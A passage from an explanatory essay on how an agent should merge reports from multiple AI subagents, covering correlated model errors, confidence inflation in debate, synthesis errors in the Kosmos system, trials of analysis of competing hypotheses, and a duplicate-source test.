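*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

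Some wrong options tempt almost anyone, including people, so models should be expected to share wrong answers more often than if they chose at random. Whatever the cause, the agreement can mislead an integrating agent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model knew the answer.

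*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were scored against the majority label of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

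All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than the rest; the panel was right on only 63.1% of the other items. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456.

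Running one model many times has a similar limit, which a developer could easily miss. Combining the runs can average out their random variation, but not an error in the model's usual answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Runs of the same model varied almost independently around its usual answer to a question, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Different models' usual answers tended to be wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. In one comparison, combining 15 models did not reduce this bias, whereas it would have reduced it by a factor of 3.9 if the models' biases had been independent. Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed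 the average error by only about 5%.

Average correlation can also understate the risk that every agent fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition mathematics. Every model missed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%. The estimate is imprecise because 17 is a small count, and the 90% interval for the observed rate runs from 1.7 to 3.4 times the predicted rate. The models may also have given different wrong answers to these problems, and an integrating agent would then at least have seen that they disagreed.

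### Whether mixing models helps

An obvious remedy is to use subagents from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why the benefit may be small. If two models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p and q, and their errors have a correlation of r, then:

chance that both accept a false claim = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

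If two models each accept 10% of false claims, both would accept 1% of false claims if their errors were independent, and 3.7% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would reduce the 3.7% to 2.8%, while keeping it at 0.3 and halving each model's error rate would reduce it to 1.7%. A less similar model is therefore a poor choice if it is also less accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, using simple classifiers that read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When they used the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were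 false. (Half of the claims in such paired tests are false, probably a higher share than most subagents report.)

They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester asks both models about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they have certainly made a shared error. The check misses cases where both models accept only the false statement, so it gives a minimum for the number of shared errors.

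Kohli's results are just as discouraging. Pairs of models from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. However, Chen found that a varied group beat a uniform one when the members were equally good, so mixing models is worth trying if it doesn't require using less accurate models. The agents in these experiments did not search different sources, though that is the easiest kind of independence to arrange in a research pipeline. Subagents sent to a company register, a court archive and a newspaper may have less correlated errors than any mix of models reading the same page.

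### Confidence that grows in discussion

The reports in the examples so far did not influence one another. But when agents discuss a question, each reads answers that its own earlier answer may have influenced, much like the two robots exchanging estimates.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) tracked agents' stated confidence in a study of 7,300 debates and similar runs. In the usual setup, three to seven agents answered a question separately and gave a confidence score. They then saw one another's answers, scores and explanations, and could revise for up to four more rounds. Average confidence rose by 5.5 points, to 93.1, in debates that ended with the right answer, and by 10.5 points, to 89.3, in those that ended with a wrong one.

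Subtracting the gains gives starting averages of about 88 and 79. Confidence therefore differed by about 9 points before discussion between debates that would end well and those that would not, but by under 4 points afterward. Part of this narrowing occurs because scores near 88 have less room to rise than scores near 79, but an integrating agent that reads only the final scores still loses more than half of a useful signal.

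Agents became more confident after changing their answers, by 10.6 points in debates that ended correctly and 7.4 points in those that did not. Switching to a group's answer can be reasonable, but holding the new answer more firmly than the old one is harder to justify unless the agent has seen new evidence, not just another agent's opinion.

Agreement was a better sign of a correct answer when the agents reached it separately, before any discussion, but it was still sometimes wrong. When all the agents gave the same answer in the first round, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for debates that needed more rounds. Easy questions probably account for much of that difference.

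*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) models a similar process in which an agent is more likely to adopt a claim if its source is confident. In a system of six agents that exchanged answers for five rounds, checking claims externally, reducing trust in unreliable agents and isolating the worst ones together lowered the rate of false, unsupported claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. The result doesn't show how much each measure contributed.

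As with herding, the risk for parallel subagents begins in the second round. If the lead agent has sent them first-round conclusions, it should treat any agreement between the rounds as partly a repetition of those conclusions. The original confidence scores are worth keeping because the subagents gave them before seeing the shared conclusions.

### When redundant agents fail to help

Developers of safety-critical hardware often install three copies of a component and let them vote. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, analyzed what happens when the components are language models. In their November study, a system of three agents fails if the merging step fails or if at least two agents do:

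chance of failure = v + (1 − v) × k

Here v is the chance that the merge fails, and k is the chance that two or more agents fail. If three independent agents each fail 10% of the time, k is 2.8%, a large improvement on a single agent. But if the merge fails 5% of the time, the system fails 7.7% of the time, and adding agents cannot bring that below 5%.

Copies also cannot correct an error that they all receive from an earlier step. Tunctürk and colleagues tested a system that finds a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency website and extracts the official hazard statements. If the first agent opened the wrong chemical's page, three extractors could read it perfectly and agree on the wrong statements.

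Three models were each given saved copies of the correct pages for nine substances, ten times each. On substances with more than one hazard statement, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 69, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 70. Voting left one error in 70 runs, correcting nearly all of the weaker models' mistakes but doing no better than GPT-5-mini alone. That error occurred after a server fault removed Gemini's answer. A hazard then counted only if both remaining models listed it, and one of them omitted it.

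The experiment covered only nine substances, and all of Gemini's errors were on one of them, so it can't establish which model is best or how correlated their failures are. It does illustrate why a team has to beat the best available agent rather than its average member, since a developer without redundancy would presumably choose the best one.

The debates that Pitre and colleagues studied suggest that money is better spent on giving agents access to retrieved evidence than on adding more agents. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, while access to retrieved evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

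### Claims that exist only in the synthesis

An integrating agent can be overconfident even when it counts no evidence twice. It may combine well-sourced findings from two reports by assuming a link that no source supports, and so draw a conclusion that neither subagent reached.

Kosmos, a research system from Edison Scientific, provides a rare measurement of this problem. Given a dataset and a goal, it runs data analysis and literature search agents in parallel for up to 12 hours, collects their results in a shared store and writes several reports. Every statement in the reports cites either a paper or the code behind it. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check each of 102 statements from three reports without seeing the cited code or paper.

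| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The percentages are consistent with 55 statements about data, 28 about literature and 19 that combined the two, with 11 of those 19 accurate. With so few synthesis statements, their true accuracy rate could plausibly be between 36% and 77%. The gap in accuracy is still probably real, but a sample from three reports is weak evidence about other topics. Interpretations are also harder to check than calculations, so the scientists may have disagreed with some that were defensible.

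A lower rate for synthesis is expected if a combined claim needs a correct analysis, a correct reading of the literature and a correct link between them. The first two are both correct about 70% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. A link that is correct 82% of the time would then bring the total down to 57.9%. The integrating agent could therefore be as reliable as the subagents at its own step and still produce much less reliable claims than they do. A reader who sees the overall figure of 79.4% would trust these combined claims too much, and they are often the ones a report presents as its discoveries.

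An independent check of Kosmos found similarly mixed results. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, examined three of its hypotheses in radiation biology by comparing each with what randomly chosen genes would achieve on the same data:

- Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. In four cell lines the relation ran weakly in the opposite direction, and 76% of random gene sets showed one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat counted the hypothesis as false.
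- It also proposed that two genes, OGT and CDO1, predict how strongly breast cancer cells respond. OGT did no better than many random genes. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response, which only 0.39% of random genes matched.
- A set of 12 genes, meant to predict the return of prostate cancer, ranked patients better than about 98% of random sets. But its estimated effect on risk was unremarkable, so they called the result uncertain.

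Their verdicts are somewhat firmer than the data allow. Four cell lines are too few to either refute or support the relation Kosmos reported. The success of CDO1 needs a test on new data, because Kosmos chose the gene after analyzing the same dataset, and 39 in every 10,000 genes would do as well. The comparison with random genes is still useful, because Kosmos could support the p53 hypothesis with a plausible biological story, and a second agent reading that story might well have agreed with it.

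### A duplicate-source test

A developer can test for overconfident fusion by copying one source under several names and checking whether the integrating agent becomes more certain. The test needs about 100 claims with known answers, and three sets of saved reports for each:

| Version | What the integrating agent receives | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One report on one document | The starting probability |
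| Copies | Five reports on rewritten copies of that document, each under a different outlet's name | The same probability |
| Separate | Five reports on five separate documents of similar quality | A higher probability |

The copies should differ in wording, as news stories based on one press release do, but each report should mention the original. The integrating agent merges every set several times and gives a probability for the claim. The tester converts the probabilities to log odds, after limiting them to between 1% and 99% so that a single answer of "certain" can't dominate the average. The results combine into one figure:

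credit given to copies = (log odds with copies − log odds with one report) ÷ (log odds with separate documents − log odds with one report)

An agent that ignores copies scores 0, and one that treats them as independent sources scores 1. Suppose the average odds are 3 to 1 with one report, 9 to 1 with copies and 24 to 1 with separate documents. The odds rise threefold with copies and eightfold with separate documents, so the score is log 3 ÷ log 8, or 0.53. The agent therefore gives copies about half as much weight as independent confirmation. The test needs the separate documents to distinguish an agent that discounts copies from one that ignores all evidence. An agent that always answered 75% would show no rise in either case, and the denominator would be zero.

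The tester should then remove every mention of the original document and run the copies again. If certainty rises only in this second run, the integrating agent can recognize shared origins, and the developer needs to make sure that subagents report them. Some increase is reasonable without those mentions, because the agent can't rule out five separate sources. If certainty rises in both runs, the problem is in how the agent merges the reports.

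The copied document should be wrong for half of the claims. The tester can then compare the agent's stated probabilities with the truth and see whether it was also overconfident about the single report. The wording of the final text needs a separate check, because an agent may keep its probability at 75% and still write that "multiple sources confirm" the claim, much as the Iraq estimate did with a story that came mainly from Curveball.

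## Whether structured analytic techniques work

An integrating agent could guard against many of the errors described so far by following a written procedure for weighing reports. Intelligence agencies already have dozens of such procedures, known as structured analytic techniques, and a developer can paste one into a prompt in minutes. A 2004 US law made the techniques part of intelligence work, and Directive 203 requires analysts to use techniques that reveal and reduce bias. But the agencies mostly assumed that the techniques helped, and taught them for years with little testing.

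### Four techniques for weighing reports

In a key assumptions check, analysts list the premises behind a judgment and question each one. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a review for the research organization RAND, describes a CIA paper built around such a check. The CIA analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared view. For each, they set out the evidence for and against it, the gaps in that evidence, what would follow if the assumption were wrong, and any sign that it had once been true but no longer was.

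In devil's advocacy, someone argues against the prevailing judgment, whether or not they believe the argument. In a team A/team B exercise, two groups each build the best case for a different explanation. Artner and colleagues praised one such CIA paper for developing both explanations fully instead of settling for what everyone could accept, but the paper didn't make clear whether the analysts really disagreed or had only taken sides for the exercise. An integrating agent also needs to know whether a subagent's disagreement is real or assigned. If the lead agent ordered a subagent to argue for an explanation, the subagent's report is not a minority finding, because it would have argued for that explanation whatever the evidence showed.

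The best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts compare every explanation with every item of evidence and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. Heuer's own account, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommends it for controversial questions, where analysts may want to leave a record of how they reached their judgment.

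### Competing hypotheses, step by step

ACH has eight steps:

1. List all the explanations that could be true.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each item of evidence. Rate how consistent each item is with each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove the items that fit every explanation about equally well, because they can't help to choose between them.
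5. Add up the negative ratings in each column and ignore the positive ones. The explanation whose total is closest to zero ranks as the most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few important items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations that would support or contradict them.

Suppose a user asks why a company closed a factory. The subagents' reports suggest that the company lost its main customer, that the factory failed a safety inspection, or that the company moved production abroad. The integrating agent rates five items:

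| Evidence | Lost customer | Failed inspection | Moved abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping record: the machines left for a foreign port a week before the closure | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Inspection report from the month before: no serious faults | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Newspaper 1: the company denies moving production | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Newspaper 2: the same denial | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Newspaper 3: the same denial | 1 | 1 | −1 |
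| **Total of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−4** | **−3** |

The lost customer ranks first, the move abroad second and the failed inspection last. Anyone who doubts the result can see which ratings produced it, which is one clear advantage of the matrix over a vote among subagents.

### Where the count goes wrong

The three newspapers may all be quoting one press release. If the integrating agent merges their rows, the total for the move abroad becomes −1 and that explanation ranks first. The check at step 6 could reveal this, but only if the agent questions all three stories together, because removing just one produces a tie.

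*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) points out that ACH gives no guidance on evidence that isn't independent. It also cites an experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened the tendency, perhaps because people give the same rating to two rows that look alike.

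ACH can also let several weak items outweigh a strong one. Suppose the two explanations start at even odds, the shipment is nine times as likely if the company was moving production as if it had lost a customer, and a denial is 1.5 times as likely if the company was not moving. By the odds formula given earlier, the shipment and one denial put the odds at 9 ÷ 1.5, or 6 to 1, in favor of the move. Three independent denials would lower them to 9 ÷ 1.5³, or about 2.7 to 1. With three denials, ACH would still rank the lost customer first, because its ratings give the shipment the weight of two denials when it should have the weight of more than five.

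A software version of ACH reduces this problem by weighting each rating by the credibility and relevance of the evidence. In the version that Karvetski and Mandel tested, a highly inconsistent item of high quality counts −4 and a mildly inconsistent item of low quality counts −0.5. The move abroad in the example would then rank first, at −1.5 against −4 for the lost customer. But the weights are the same whether three items come from three sources or are copies of one, so a dozen copies would reverse the ranking again.

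Ignoring the shipment's support for the move abroad is harmless, because the shipment still affects the ranking by counting against the other two explanations. But an item that strongly supports one explanation and is neutral about the others adds nothing to any total. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an extreme case, in which an explanation with four highly consistent items and one highly inconsistent item loses to an explanation with only one mildly consistent item and one mildly inconsistent item.

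They suggest that the rule may come from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. His argument applies to universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves. An explanation for a factory closure is a claim about one event, and a single piece of contrary evidence rarely rules it out.

The ratings also depend on where each analyst draws the line between −1 and −2. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against explanation A and that three count somewhat more strongly against B. All three give A a total of −5. The analyst who is quickest to use −2 gives B a total of −6 and so prefers A. The middle analyst gives B −5, a tie, and the most reluctant gives it −3 and prefers B. (The paper states the two unequal rankings the wrong way round, but the example still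 works.)

### One trial, two papers

Mandel and colleagues tested whether ACH helps by giving 50 British intelligence analysts a puzzle with a known answer. A captured man belonged to one of four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of a region's population. The analysts received twelve facts about him, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and the share of each tribe with each trait. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the four tribes, in the same order.

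The researchers randomly assigned half of the analysts to train in ACH first and use it on the puzzle. The other half worked however they liked and took the training afterward. On average, the trained analysts' probabilities were off by 26 percentage points and the untrained analysts' by 21. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for ACH to an 11-point disadvantage.

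Both groups also gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% for the trained analysts and 154% for the others. ACH did help analysts judge which facts were useful. The trained analysts' usefulness ratings correlated at 0.68 with an objective measure, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group. But trained analysts who rated usefulness better did not give more accurate probabilities.

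Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, report on the same 50 analysts and the same puzzle, so the two papers count as one trial. The later paper examines the analysts' written work:

| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which facts were most informative | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
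| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached the conclusion that their own scores implied | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(The totals in the last column vary because the researchers couldn't determine every measure for every analyst.)

Just 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only inconsistencies. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which makes more sense than the rule they had learned. The trial therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after a half-day course, rather than ACH applied exactly as taught. The control group did not rely on intuition alone, since 14 members drew a matrix with hypotheses as columns without being told to.

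Defenders of ACH can fairly object that the puzzle was unlike intelligence work. It supplied all the explanations and a percentage for every clue, so it couldn't test whether ACH prompts analysts to think of explanations they would have missed. The tribes' unequal sizes also put ACH at a disadvantage, because the method has no step for using such information. The researchers reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on an ambiguous one. That is plausible for combining evidence, but it doesn't answer the objection about missed explanations.

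### What did raise accuracy

Mandel and colleagues made larger gains by correcting the analysts' numbers afterward. The first correction, which they call coherentization, changes the probabilities as little as possible until they obey the rules of probability. If an analyst gives four exclusive explanations 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%. The closest set that adds up to 100% subtracts 5 points from each, giving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. (Dividing each number by the total is simpler and did slightly better in this trial.)

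This correction cut the average error by 35%, from 23 points to 15, and nearly erased the difference between the two groups. Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts cut the error to 9 points, 61% below the original. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts.

These percentages need a baseline. Mandel and colleagues applied the correction to random numbers as well, and the remaining two comparisons in the table follow from the correct probabilities:

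| Answers | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| The analysts' original answers | 23 |
| Random numbers, corrected | 21 |
| The analysts' answers, corrected | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13 |
| The tribes' shares of the population | 10 |
| Average of all 50 analysts, corrected | 9 |

The correction removes an arithmetic mistake without adding knowledge, and it improved random numbers by about the same proportion as it improved the analysts' answers. After the correction, a typical analyst was still slightly less accurate than someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25%. The average of 50 analysts did about as well as someone who copied the population shares from the question.

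Averaging over larger groups did bring the ranking of the tribes closer to the right order, while averaging random numbers did not. The 50 analysts had all read the same evidence, so averaging could cancel their individual errors without discarding any information. When subagents have each found separate evidence, their estimates need to be combined with the pooling formula instead.

Trees that show how many cases out of a total fall into each group are a different kind of structure that also looks promising. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (2015), Mandel briefly trained 43 analysts to arrange information in these trees before judging probabilities. Karvetski and Mandel report that before the training, only 53% of the analysts consistently chose the option they had just judged more probable, compared with 83% afterward. Unlike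 the ACH matrix, the tree leads an analyst through the correct calculation.

### Other trials of competing hypotheses

Earlier experiments were too small to be conclusive. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Lehner and colleagues, with 24 participants, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The bias fell only in participants without analytic experience, partly because those with experience were less biased to begin with. The RAND review lists a 2004 Mitre Corporation experiment with the same result, probably the same study. It also cites a 2000 experiment in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy on one problem but had little effect on another.

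Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment is the most directly relevant to anchoring. Karvetski and Mandel report that it used an intelligence scenario and that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received evidence.

Karvetski and Mandel tried to make their own test more realistic by giving the evidence labels like those an all-source analyst sees, such as "likely" or "fairly reliable", instead of exact percentages. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases contained a background check and statements from two informants. ACH users were no more coherent than people who used no technique. They also tended to treat evidence that favored neither explanation as if it supported the one it mentioned. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment can't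 show whether ACH affected accuracy.

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) reports a separate experiment comparing ACH with a method based on Bayes' rule. Neither method improved accuracy or dealt properly with correlated evidence, but correcting and averaging the probabilities again produced large gains. The Bayesian method's failure suggests that a sound formula doesn't help if people count the same evidence twice.

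The most recent of these experiments, *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024), tested the layout of the matrix rather than the whole technique. In one study, 161 university staff and students compared two hypotheses using twelve items of evidence. Those who saw the hypotheses as rows were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than those who saw them as columns (the ACH layout) or as paragraphs. The layout did not affect whether people considered the credibility of the evidence.

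In the other study, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets worked with ACH-style matrices but were not told to use the counting rule. About 66% weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on inconsistent evidence, as ACH prescribes. Almost everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who counted inconsistencies changed theirs, but that group had only nine people.

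The paper also summarizes a trial by Maegherman and colleagues, in which 191 law students investigated a suspect. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias both preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and gave similar estimates of guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group used the matrix. Confirmation bias was less common in both the Dutch and the legal samples than advocates of ACH assume, so the technique had little to correct.

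The negative evidence is consistent but comes from a small group of researchers. Mandel co-authored four of the papers on ACH experiments described here, and Dhami co-authored three. Independent trials with realistic problems would be more informative than another trial of the same kind.

### More favorable reviews

Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, is more positive. Drawing on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, it finds moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Coulthart's 2017 article reaches a similar conclusion, which Mandel and colleagues reject because the studies of ACH were small, often lacked a proper control group and rarely measured accuracy.

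The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Coulthart also found that weighting evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. An experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. ACH differs from an ordinary list of pros and cons mainly in its rule of counting only the inconsistencies, so the finding supports ACH's matrix more than that rule. Coulthart's review found that conflict tends to improve analysis, which fits the earlier evidence for keeping minority findings visible.

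In the RAND review, only 6 of 29 CIA assessments from two weeks in 2014 explicitly used a structured analytic technique. Artner and colleagues judged that those 6 considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others often assumed that current trends would continue. They call their study a pilot and draw no firm conclusions. They knew which assessments used a technique when they judged them, and they did not check whether the forecasts came true. Analysts may also choose these techniques for questions that already invite several answers, which could explain the wider range. None of the 6 dealt with a purely factual question, so the review is little help with a task like finding out who sits on a board.

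Artner and colleagues also cite academic studies in which devil's advocacy failed to make people reconsider their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident. This may be because a group that hears a weak objection feels it has tested its view. An integrating agent could likewise cite a subagent's token objection as proof that it considered the alternatives.

### Bias, noise and transparency

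Mandel and Tetlock argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018) that the approach has two flaws, drawing partly on a critique by Welton Chang and colleagues from the same year. One is that the techniques correct for a bias in only one direction. Training warns analysts about overconfidence, but studies of real intelligence forecasts have found underconfidence. If an analyst's probabilities are already 10 points too cautious, a warning that makes them 10 points more cautious doubles the error.

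The other flaw is neglect of noise, meaning unsystematic variation between analysts or between one analyst's judgments on different days. A standard formula shows why noise matters as much as bias:

average squared error = bias² + variance of the noise

If an analyst's estimates are 10 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, their average squared error is 100 + 100, or 200. A technique that removes the bias but raises the standard deviation to 15 points increases that error to 225. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can add noise in this way because it doesn't define what makes evidence "consistent" with an explanation. One analyst may rate how likely the evidence is if the explanation is true, another how likely the explanation is given the evidence, and a third how well the two seem to match.

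Mandel and Tetlock propose this as a hypothesis to test, and the trial with 50 analysts gives it some support. Trained analysts applied their scoring rules less consistently than untrained analysts did, though few of the untrained analysts had a rule to compare.

Heuer doubted that such tests were necessary or even feasible. In a 2010 online discussion, he suggested that common sense might be enough to show that starting from several hypotheses works better than weighing the pros and cons of one. Unless an experiment reproduced exactly how agencies use ACH, he would "stick with my common sense judgment". He was right that realism matters, but by that standard almost no experiment could count against the technique.

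A better defense is that a written procedure is valuable even if it doesn't change accuracy. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that the techniques force analysts to state their reasoning and examine alternatives. Artner and colleagues add that readers who can see the reasoning can challenge it with different assumptions or new information. For example, a reader of the factory matrix who knows that the three newspapers quoted the same press release can quickly correct the ranking.

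Transparency has this benefit only if the matrix determines the conclusion. In the 2019 analysis, 9 of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so a reader who checked their ratings would not have been checking the basis for their conclusions. The matrix also has to show where each item came from, because a reader can't tell from the ratings alone that three rows share one source.

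### Whether the techniques transfer to language models

A developer who adds ACH to an integrating agent's instructions assumes that the agent makes the same mistakes as human analysts, that ACH reduces those mistakes in people, and that it would work in a model for the same reasons.

An integrating agent's mistakes only partly resemble those of human analysts. The order of the evidence had little effect on wrong answers when Xiao and Yu's models received it all at once, so an integrating agent that waits for every report may have less of the bias that ACH is meant to treat. Counting copies as separate sources is a more serious risk for such an agent, and ACH seems to have made people worse at avoiding that mistake. Other errors happen before the ACH matrix exists. If a subagent leaves out a caveat, no technique applied to the reports can recover it.

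The weakest assumption is that ACH works in people. The larger trials found no gain in accuracy or coherence, and the evidence for the other three techniques is mixed or very limited. A key assumptions check may still be useful because it looks for bad premises in the plan, which can affect every report. But Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence that particular techniques correct the problems they target.

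The poor results in people don't prove that ACH would fail in a model, because the reasons people do badly may not apply. People find it hard to keep many comparisons in mind, and they skip steps. A model has all the reports in its context window, and ordinary software can make it fill in every cell and then add up the totals correctly. That would fix the inconsistency seen in the trial, but it would also apply the counting rule more faithfully than analysts do, including in cases like the factory matrix, where the rule gives the wrong answer.

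A model could also rate items to fit a conclusion it has already reached. A developer can make this harder by having a fresh copy of the model rate each item without seeing the other ratings or the draft answer. It would be better still to have the copy estimate how likely the item is under each explanation, then use software to multiply the likelihood ratios. Under a method in a British defence manual, analysts answer a similar question but then add up the scores.

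Coherence correction is the safest technique to borrow, because the arithmetic is the same whether a person or an AI agent makes the estimates. If an integrating agent assigns probabilities of 60%, 40% and 30% to three mutually exclusive explanations, software can detect that the total exceeds 100% and either correct the estimates or ask the agent to reconsider.

Direct evidence from models suggests that parts of these techniques have large but unpredictable effects. In the experiments described earlier, telling the model to seek contrary evidence and using a devil's advocate each raised accuracy with one model and lowered it with another. A technique that works with one model therefore needs to be retested when the developer changes models.

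Developers can package a technique as a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. A fair trial would give the same saved reports to an agent with the ACH skill, an agent with no skill, and an agent with equally long instructions to think carefully and list the evidence on each side. Without the third group, the tester couldn't tell whether a gain came from ACH or from the extra reasoning. A fourth group could use the matrix but replace the inconsistency count with likelihood ratios, to separate the effect of the matrix layout from the effect of the counting rule. The reports should include copied sources, and the tester should score the agent's probabilities as well as its choices, since an agent can pick the right explanation and still be far too confident.

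A technique can guard against one error while leaving another untouched, which is why the copied sources matter. Suppose three agents investigate why a website went down. Each has to list evidence against its own explanation, and the system treats agreement among them as corroboration. All three read the same log, in which a wrong clock setting makes a database update appear to come just before the failure. Each agent searches the log in good faith for contrary evidence, finds none and blames the update. The system becomes more confident with each matching report, although checking the clock once would have been more informative than all three reports.

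## Designs that keep uncertainty and minority findings visible

A pipeline can discount copied evidence only if it records where each claim came from and uses that record when it merges the reports. This design does so in four stages: the subagents' reports, the merge, a check of the draft, and the final text. Experiments on AI systems support some parts of this design. Other parts come from intelligence analysis, and their value for agents is still a guess.

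### Six reports on one factory

Suppose a user asks whether a new battery factory has started commercial production. Six subagents search in different places and report back:

| Report | Source | Started? | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company press release, June 3 | Yes | × 3 |
| 2 | Newspaper story quoting the release | Yes | × 3 |
| 3 | Trade website quoting the release | Yes | × 3 |
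| 4 | Investor newsletter summarizing the newspaper story | Yes | × 3 |
| 5 | Radio interview with a haulage firm that says it collects finished batteries | Yes | × 2 |
| 6 | State safety inspection, June 10: no production line running | No | ÷ 6 |

The claim starts at even odds, and the last column shows how each report alone would change them. The numbers are invented but plausible. Companies sometimes announce a start too early, so the press release only triples the odds. The inspection divides them by only 6, because the lines might have stopped just for that day.

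An integrating agent that merges the reports in free prose might write, "Multiple sources confirm that production has begun, although an inspection found the lines idle on June 10." The word "idle" makes the contrary finding sound like a pause in production that had already started. A vote gives "yes" by five to one and drops the inspection finding. Multiplying the six reports' effects on the odds gives odds of 27 to 1 that production has begun, a probability of 96%.

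A structured merge counts the press release once. The odds are then 3 × 2 ÷ 6, or 1 to 1, so the evidence leaves the question open.

| Merge | Conclusion | What happens to the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Production has started | Becomes a minor detail |
| Vote | Production has started | Disappears |
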